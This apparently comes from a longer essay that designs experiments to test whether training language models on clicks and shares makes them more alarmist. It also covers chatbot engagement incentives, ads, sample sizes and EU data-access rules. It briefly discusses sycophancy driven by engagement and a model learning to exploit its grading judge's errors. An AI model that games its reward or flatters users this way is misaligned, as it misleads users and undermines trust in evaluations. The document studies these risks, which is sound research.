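OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. The company also pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are still a measure of engagement, and they don't show whether a user came back because the chatbot fixed her spreadsheet or because she is afraid.

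OpenAI has a commercial reason to care about engagement. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, making ChatGPT less sycophantic in 2025 also reduced engagement, and OpenAI spent much of the rest of the year looking for ways to increase engagement without bringing back the sycophancy.

OpenAI now also sells advertising in ChatGPT. *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, says that the system considers the intent behind a conversation when it matches ads to users. OpenAI's *Ad policies* limits the first ads mainly to categories such as household goods, travel and local services, and lists serious illness and loneliness among the signs of personal vulnerability. Critics worry that advertising revenue will eventually influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust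 a model to put accuracy first if it is trained to earn advertising revenue.

Anthropic keeps ads out of its chatbot, Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to optimise for engagement. Subscriptions create some of the same incentive, since people cancel services they don't use, but a subscription doesn't make each extra message more valuable to the company, as ads can.

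In the town with two contaminated taps, a frightened resident would probably ask more questions than a calm one and be more likely to click on an ad for a water filter. If developers tested several versions of a chatbot on real users and kept releasing the one that made the most money, they could push it towards alarm without ever training it on clicks or time spent.

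## How to test for a bias towards alarming claims

A university team with open models and recruited readers could test whether training on engagement makes a model's text more alarming than its sources justify. The team would need to use one measure of alarm throughout, because word counts from one experiment are very hard to compare with angry reactions from another.

### Measuring excess alarm

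Raters could borrow the way emergency services grade warnings. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a technical standard for public alerts, has codes for severity, certainty and urgency, which together separate more emphatic messages from less emphatic ones. Raters could number the levels from 0 to 3 to make a simple scale.

| Score | Severity | Likelihood | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
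| 0 | Minimal or no known threat | Not expected | No action needed any longer |
| 1 | Possible threat to life or property | Possible, up to about 50% | Act in the near future |
| 2 | Significant threat | Likely, above about 50% | Act soon |
| 3 | Extraordinary threat | Already happening | Act immediately |

The alarm $A$ in a text is the sum of its three scores, from 0 to 9. For a source $x$ and an output $y$, excess alarm is

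$$E(x,y) = A(y) - A(x)$$

Suppose raters read the full report on the town's water and score the danger to a typical household. If two of the sixty taps failed, they might give it 2 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 1 for urgency, a total of 4. They might give the headline "Lead in our water: is your family drinking it?" 2 for each, a total of 6, so its excess alarm is +2. If fifty-eight taps had failed, the report might score 7, and the same headline would slightly understate the danger, with an excess alarm of −1.

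The scale needs some changes for news. In the standard, "soon" means within the next hour, which is too short for a slow hazard such as lead pipes. The likelihood levels are also too coarse, because 3% and 48% both count as "possible". Raters should also estimate a number, such as how many of every hundred homes in the town have too much lead. The test results suggest about three. If people who have read only the headline say forty, the headline has misled them, whatever its tone.

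Raters should not know which model wrote a text or how that model was trained. It would also help if some people rated only sources and others only outputs, so that nobody adjusts one score to fit the other. In Jagiello and Hills's study, one experimenter who knew the hypothesis coded every message, and five helpers who didn't know it coded them all again. The two sets of counts agreed very closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was at least 0.96). Counting negative statements is easier than judging alarm, though. If two people's alarm scores correlate at only 0.5, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.75, and averaging five gives 0.83.

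When two models write from the same source, the source's score cancels out of the comparison between them. A mistake in rating the source therefore can't make one model look more alarmist than the other on average, but it can make both look alarmist when they aren't.

Accuracy needs its own score, covering both unsupported statements and important facts that the output omits. Missed warnings must count as errors, or a model that called every danger harmless would get a perfect result. The team could use only sources that score at most 4, which don't warrant a warning, or at least 7, which do. An output that scores 6 or more counts as a warning. A false alarm is a warning about a source that doesn't warrant one, and a missed warning is an output that scores below 6 for a source that does.

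Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as spotting tumours on X-rays, can separate a model's judgement from its readiness to warn. If $H$ is the share of real dangers it warns about and $F$ is its false alarm rate, its ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a model starts with $H$ = 90% and $F$ = 10%, so $d'$ is 2.56. If training moves it to 96% and 20%, $d'$ is 2.59. It has become readier to warn but no worse at recognising danger, and some readers might welcome the change. If $F$ rises to 20% while $H$ stays at 90%, $d'$ falls to 2.12, and readers get more false alarms with nothing in return.

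Aperstein and colleagues treat clickbait as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no label, and it is sensible to treat alarm the same way. The team should report average excess alarm alongside the counts of errors. They should also report its three parts separately, because a text that raises the severity and lowers the likelihood could otherwise score zero.

### Stage one: auditing the reward

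Before training anything, the team has to find out what each signal rewards. It needs sets of headlines that differ in valence or danger but are as similar as possible in importance, novelty, length and credibility. Four versions of one story can separate a taste for bad news from a taste for warnings:

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | New bus route will get 300 pupils home 20 minutes earlier | New bus route will get 300 pupils home 20 minutes later |
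| Danger | New bus route will keep 300 pupils off fast, unlit road | New bus route will drop 300 pupils beside fast, unlit road |

If readers like bad news in general, both headlines on the right will do better. If they pay attention to anything about danger, both in the bottom row will. A specific preference for warnings would give the bottom-right headline an advantage beyond those two effects combined. Most studies of headlines and posts so far couldn't have detected that preference, because they scored only how positive or negative the words were.

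Claims are hard to match for importance. Most people would rightly say that an unlit road matters more than a twenty-minute delay. The team could make the danger milder or the delay longer until a separate group of raters judged the versions equally important. But if negativity bias makes people overrate the importance of dangers, this procedure would remove part of the effect the team is trying to measure. It would be better to match the claims first on things anyone can count, such as the number of people affected or the money or days lost, and then report the results both with and without an adjustment for rated importance.

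Readers would see these headlines in a mock news app. They could open one of two stories, share it with other participants, rate it after reading and say which headlines they wanted to see more of. They could also send a story privately to one friend in the study, or send nothing. Private messages would not count towards engagement metrics, so researchers could use them to see what people pass on without that influence and test the claim about human behaviour separately from the claim about metrics.

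The team can then train a reward model on each signal and have each model score the same matched headlines. Reward models can score thousands of headlines without new readers. The models should also score versions of each headline with and without surface cues such as "your" or a question mark.

### Stage two: training copies of one model

Next the team trains copies of the same model on different rewards, using the same stories and the same readers' responses. If the click data came from a tabloid and the ratings from a science magazine, a difference between the trained models could come from the readers or the stories' topics rather than the rewards.

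| Reward | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| Clicks | The main test |
| Shares | Whether a public signal has a different effect |
| User ratings | Whether approval after reading has a different effect |
| Stated preferences | Whether readers ask for less alarm than they click on |
| Clicks plus accuracy | Whether rewarding accuracy prevents excess alarm |
| Clicks with the valence effect removed | Whether valence caused the change |
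| Shuffled clicks | What training does when the reward means nothing |

The accuracy condition uses the reward $r_{\text{click}} + \lambda a$, where $a$ is an output's accuracy score and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. For the valence condition, the team subtracts the advantages that it measured in stage one:

$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r_{\text{click}} - b_V V - b_D D$$

Here $V$ is how negative the text is, $D$ is how much danger it describes, and $b_V$ and $b_D$ are the extra reward for each. If readers reward the combination of negativity and danger, the combination needs its own term. Scoring the matched headlines with the adjusted reward should show that negativity and danger no longer give a headline an advantage.

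The shuffled condition works like a placebo in a drug trial. For each pair, the team decides at random whether to swap the winner and loser, then trains a reward model on the shuffled pairs and uses it to train the writer. The reward model will learn some arbitrary preferences from the noise, perhaps for semicolons. Each copy of the writer should get a fresh shuffle, so that the team can see how much its level of alarm changes when the reward has nothing to do with readers. Training on shuffled pairs may change the writer less than training on real clicks, so the team should also compare versions that have moved equally far from the reference model.

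Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compared a model trained on the most-liked comments, which had an estimated engagement score of 7.25, with one trained on randomly chosen comments, which scored 2.20. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used a fine-tuned model as its baseline instead of an untrained one, because fine-tuning itself changes what a model produces. The researchers trained three independent models for each configuration and also ran a version of their simulation in which a model's past judgements did not affect what it saw next.

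The team should train every condition at several strengths of the penalty β, which gives a sharper test than only checking whether alarming headlines become more common. A reward advantage of Δ should multiply the odds of an alarming headline by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, and the team can estimate Δ from stage one before training any writer. If Δ is 0.05, meaning that readers prefer the alarming version just over 51% of the time, and 10% of the reference model's headlines are alarming, that share should rise to 10.5% with β = 1, to 15.5% with β = 0.1 and to 58% with β = 0.02. These figures will probably be too high, because real training usually stops short of the theoretical endpoint. But if the share of alarming headlines rose just as much under the strongest penalty as under the weakest, something other than the reward would probably be responsible.

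All the ratings should use the models' raw drafts. The models should also do one task where they choose the subject, such as picking one of ten stories to promote, because a model that describes every story fairly might still always pick the one about a murder.

### Stage three: human retelling and a test feed

In the third stage, the team would give the models' outputs to people. The transmission chains could use texts from four kinds of model: the reference model and those trained on clicks, on clicks without the valence effect and on shuffled clicks. Within each condition, every chain would start from a different story, and all four conditions would use the same stories. Four people would retell each text in turn, and raters would score the last version against the original source.

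A practical way to run this online is to follow Jagiello and Hills, who opened one survey for everyone in the first position, closed it when all the messages were in, and then opened the next survey with those messages. In the new study, participants should also say how risky the topic seems before and after taking part, and decide whether to post their retelling on a board where others could read it, since people don't always share what they retell.

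The way people pass a message on could affect the result. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) used transcribed audio recordings, whereas the Warwick participants typed. The participants' mood matters as well. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports that people under acute stress amplify risk less, so a study run during a real emergency might find less amplification than one run in a quiet month.

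The test feed's machine-written posts would come in two versions, one from the reference model and one from the click-trained model. Each version would be shown both newest first and ranked by predicted engagement. Comparing these four feeds would show whether the writing model, the ranking or their combination exposes people to more excess alarm. In a separate test, professional editors would approve, rewrite or reject the drafts before anyone else saw them. If editors removed nearly all the false alarms, the problem would be much smaller for newspapers than for chatbots, which have no editor.

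### Sample sizes

The usual standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false positive and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To compare two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

At Upworthy, a negative word in a headline raised the click rate by 2.3%, from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Detecting a difference that small takes about 2.1 million views of each version. An average Upworthy headline got only about 3,800 views, so researchers would have to pool about 560 pairs of headlines.

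Even that assumes the effect is the same in every pair. If the true effect varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20%, which is plausible when editors change several words at once, the team would need about 1,160 pairs. It would need at least 610 however many people saw each one, so beyond a certain point adding more pairs helps more than adding more readers.

The mock app needs far fewer views, because every reader opens one of the two stories. With a 2.3% advantage, the favoured story would be chosen 50.6% of the time, a preference that takes about 61,000 choices to detect. Having 1,600 people make 40 choices each would be enough, although choosing between two headlines on request isn't quite the same as clicking on one while browsing normally.

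| Comparison | Difference to detect | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a live site | 1.39% or 1.42% | 2.1 million views per version |
| Choices in the mock app | 50% or 50.6% | 61,000 choices |
| Reward model scores | 0.2 standard deviations | 200 matched pairs |
| False alarms | 10% or 15% | 680 outputs per model |
| False alarms, smaller rise | 10% or 12% | 3,800 outputs per model |
| Alarm at the end of a chain | 0.5 standard deviations | 64 chains per condition |
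| Perceived risk after using a feed | 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 people per feed |

A sample of 680 outputs is enough to compare two particular models, but not two ways of training. Copies trained on the same reward can turn out differently just because they saw the examples in a different order. If their false alarm rates varied with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the team would need about five copies per condition with 680 outputs each. Six copies with 300 outputs each would do about as well and require about half as much rating.

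Seven rewards at three penalty strengths, with six copies of each combination, makes 126 models. Training them should take relatively little compute with LoRA, the method El and Zou used on models with eight billion parameters. LoRA adds small adjustable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Rating the outputs would probably take more effort. If each model wrote 300 outputs from sources that called for a warning and 300 from sources that didn't, and three people each spent 20 seconds on every output, the rating would take about 1,260 hours in total.

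The team should also name one main comparison in advance, such as clicks against shuffled clicks at the middle penalty. If the team treated six comparisons as equally important, the standard correction for multiple tests would raise the number of outputs needed from 680 to about 1,050.

The sample size in a chain study is the number of chains, because the people in a chain influence each other. Jagiello and Hills compared 154 messages from 14 chains as though the messages were independent. If messages in the same chain had a correlation of 0.3, the 154 would provide only about as much information as 39 independent ones. With seven chains per topic, a comparison of chain averages could reliably detect only a very large difference, of at least about 1.6 standard deviations.

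### Results that would support or refute each link

| Link | Support | Limit | Refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People transmit negative claims more readily | Readers send the bad-news versions to friends more often | The effect appears only for dangers or certain listeners | Good and bad news travel equally well |
| Engagement metrics record the preference | The same versions get more clicks or shares | One signal favours them and others don't | No signal favours them |
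| Training shifts outputs towards alarm | Click-trained models raise more false alarms than shuffled ones, especially with a weak penalty | The rise appears only with some rewards or very weak penalties | False alarms don't rise at any penalty strength |
| The shifted outputs reach people | Excess alarm remains after editing, retelling and ranking | It remains in feeds but editors remove it | People see no more of it than they do with the reference model |

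A small study can easily miss a real effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute the third link by itself. To refute it, the team would have to rule out any rise large enough to matter. With a false alarm rate near 10%, about 1,700 outputs per model would narrow the margin of error to two percentage points either way, before allowing for differences between copies.

If false alarms rise, the condition without the valence effect is the most informative. If the rise disappears in that condition, readers' preference for bad news or danger caused it. If the rise remains, training on clicks still produces false alarms, but for some other reason, such as a preference for mystery or short sentences. A company would want to fix the problem in either case, but removing the advantage of bad news would work only if the preference for bad news or danger was the cause.

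If instead the models trained on clicks and on shuffled clicks both raised more false alarms than the reference model, fine-tuning itself would be making them more alarmist, regardless of what readers preferred.

If people sent bad news to their friends but clicked on good news more and rated it higher, that would count strongly against the inference. This result would be compatible with everything psychologists have found about rumours, but training a system on those clicks and ratings would be unlikely to make it alarmist.

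### Judges, topics and tired audiences

The team will be tempted to let a language model do the 1,260 hours of rating. Suppose an AI judge recognises 80% of false alarms and wrongly flags 10% of other outputs. A true rise from 10% to 15% will then look like a rise from 17% to 20.5%, and detecting it will take about 1,950 outputs per model instead of 680. If the team knows the judge's hit rate $h$ and its rate of wrong flags $f$, it can recover the true rate $p$ from the observed rate $q$:

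$$p = \frac{q - f}{h - f}$$

This correction fails if the judge's error rate differs between models. A judge that over-flags the word "shocking" might wrongly flag 16% of the click-trained model's harmless outputs but only 10% of the reference model's. False alarms would then appear to rise by more than five points even if their true rate were unchanged. Humans should therefore rate a random sample of outputs from every condition, and their ratings should decide any disagreement. The judge that scores accuracy during training must not also score the final outputs, because a model may learn to exploit that judge's errors.

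Simulated readers are useful for finding bugs before the real study, but they can't supply its main result, because El and Zou's findings changed depending on how they described their audience, and because simulated readers don't worry about lead as real readers might.

The mix of topics can also mislead. In the Brazilian study, a model that wrote comments accepting climate change had an estimated engagement score of 3.23, compared with 1.91 for one that denied it. A team that studied only climate might conclude that audiences reward warnings in general, when they might just agree with the warning about climate change. The stories should cover health, crime, money, politics and harmless local news in fixed proportions, and some topics should appear only in the final test.

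Short trials will miss any fatigue among readers, so the test feed should run for at least eight weeks, preferably longer. Some groups should get an AI writer that the team keeps retraining on that group's latest responses. With 1,570 people per feed, the study could detect a fall from 80% to 75% in the share still visiting at the end. But people paid to use a feed will put up with more than ordinary readers, so the study could still underestimate how many would leave.

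### Showing people false alarms

A study of false alarms has to show them to participants, a few of whom may believe them. Debriefing participants afterwards may not be enough to correct those beliefs. In the Warwick experiment, reading the four original balanced articles didn't reliably make people's messages less negative, and a debriefing is usually much shorter.

The safest approach is to use invented towns and products, so that any false belief that remains after the debriefing won't be about a real place or product. Participants should know beforehand that some items may be wrong, be free to leave at any time, and have no way to share the items outside the study. Using invented towns and products makes the experiment less realistic, since people are unlikely to feel threatened by a warning about a town that doesn't exist. For the longer feed trial, the team could use real stories but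 exclude medical advice and anything that might lead people to take immediate action.

The OASIS standard for emergency alerts requires emergency planners to label each message as actual, exercise, system, test or draft, so that nobody evacuates because of a test. A research team can't label each false alarm without spoiling the experiment, but it can label the whole feed as a study.

Calm feeds carry a risk too, because someone could get hurt if the team's ranker pushes down a real flood warning. Official emergency messages should therefore stay outside the experiment and appear at the top of every feed.

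### What outsiders can test and what needs company data

Outsiders can already do most of this. The Upworthy archive provides real clicks, open models can generate the text, and recruited readers can supply the other signals. But the results would apply only to the models they tested. To find out whether a commercial system has come to favour alarming claims, researchers would need the company's reward models, earlier versions of its writing model, its unfiltered drafts and months of data on return visits.

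The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal route to some of this data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies have to give researchers access to data and assess risks, including those to public health, civic discourse and mental wellbeing. A study of excess alarm should fall within those categories. Most news sites are far too small for these rules to apply, so a team that wanted a newspaper's headline tests would have to ask the newspaper for them.

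Researchers who want internal data must apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what they may request, including what individual users saw and engaged with, the data behind recommendations, the cost per click of advertisements and the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a feature on real users. These data would cover much of stage one. The regulation also says that commercial considerations shouldn't automatically justify a refusal. But the rules concern data that a company already holds, so researchers probably can't use them to make Meta train a new ad writer on shuffled clicks.

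In practice, the route has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. Almost four months later, the team heard that it had failed five of seven criteria. Among other problems, it hadn't given enough evidence that it was independent of commercial interests. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access.

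Regulators had still approved no applications for vetted access by mid-September, according to a conference talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. However, AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for access. Applicants don't have to be based in the EU, but they need a separate application for each platform.

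Public data is easier to get because researchers can ask the platform directly, without vetted status. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access, and then made clear that platforms can't use high prices to restrict research, reject people for their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report that the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems in July 2026. Public posts are enough to study which claims spread, but they don't show who saw a post and ignored it, so researchers can't use them to calculate shares per reader.

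The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say the resulting duties will apply from January 2027. Researchers could then request internal data about ChatGPT's search function. It is still unclear whether the rules also cover ordinary conversations, where a frightened user would be most likely to ask about her water.

Britain has no equivalent yet. Parliament has given the government the power to create a system for researchers, according to Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*. But a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026) shows that the government hadn't published a consultation on the rules by the end of March 2026.

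Before applying anywhere, a team could read what the companies have already disclosed. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of the platforms' risk assessments and audits that researchers can search with an AI assistant. If a company mentions testing whether its ranking favours frightening posts, the team can ask for that test by name.
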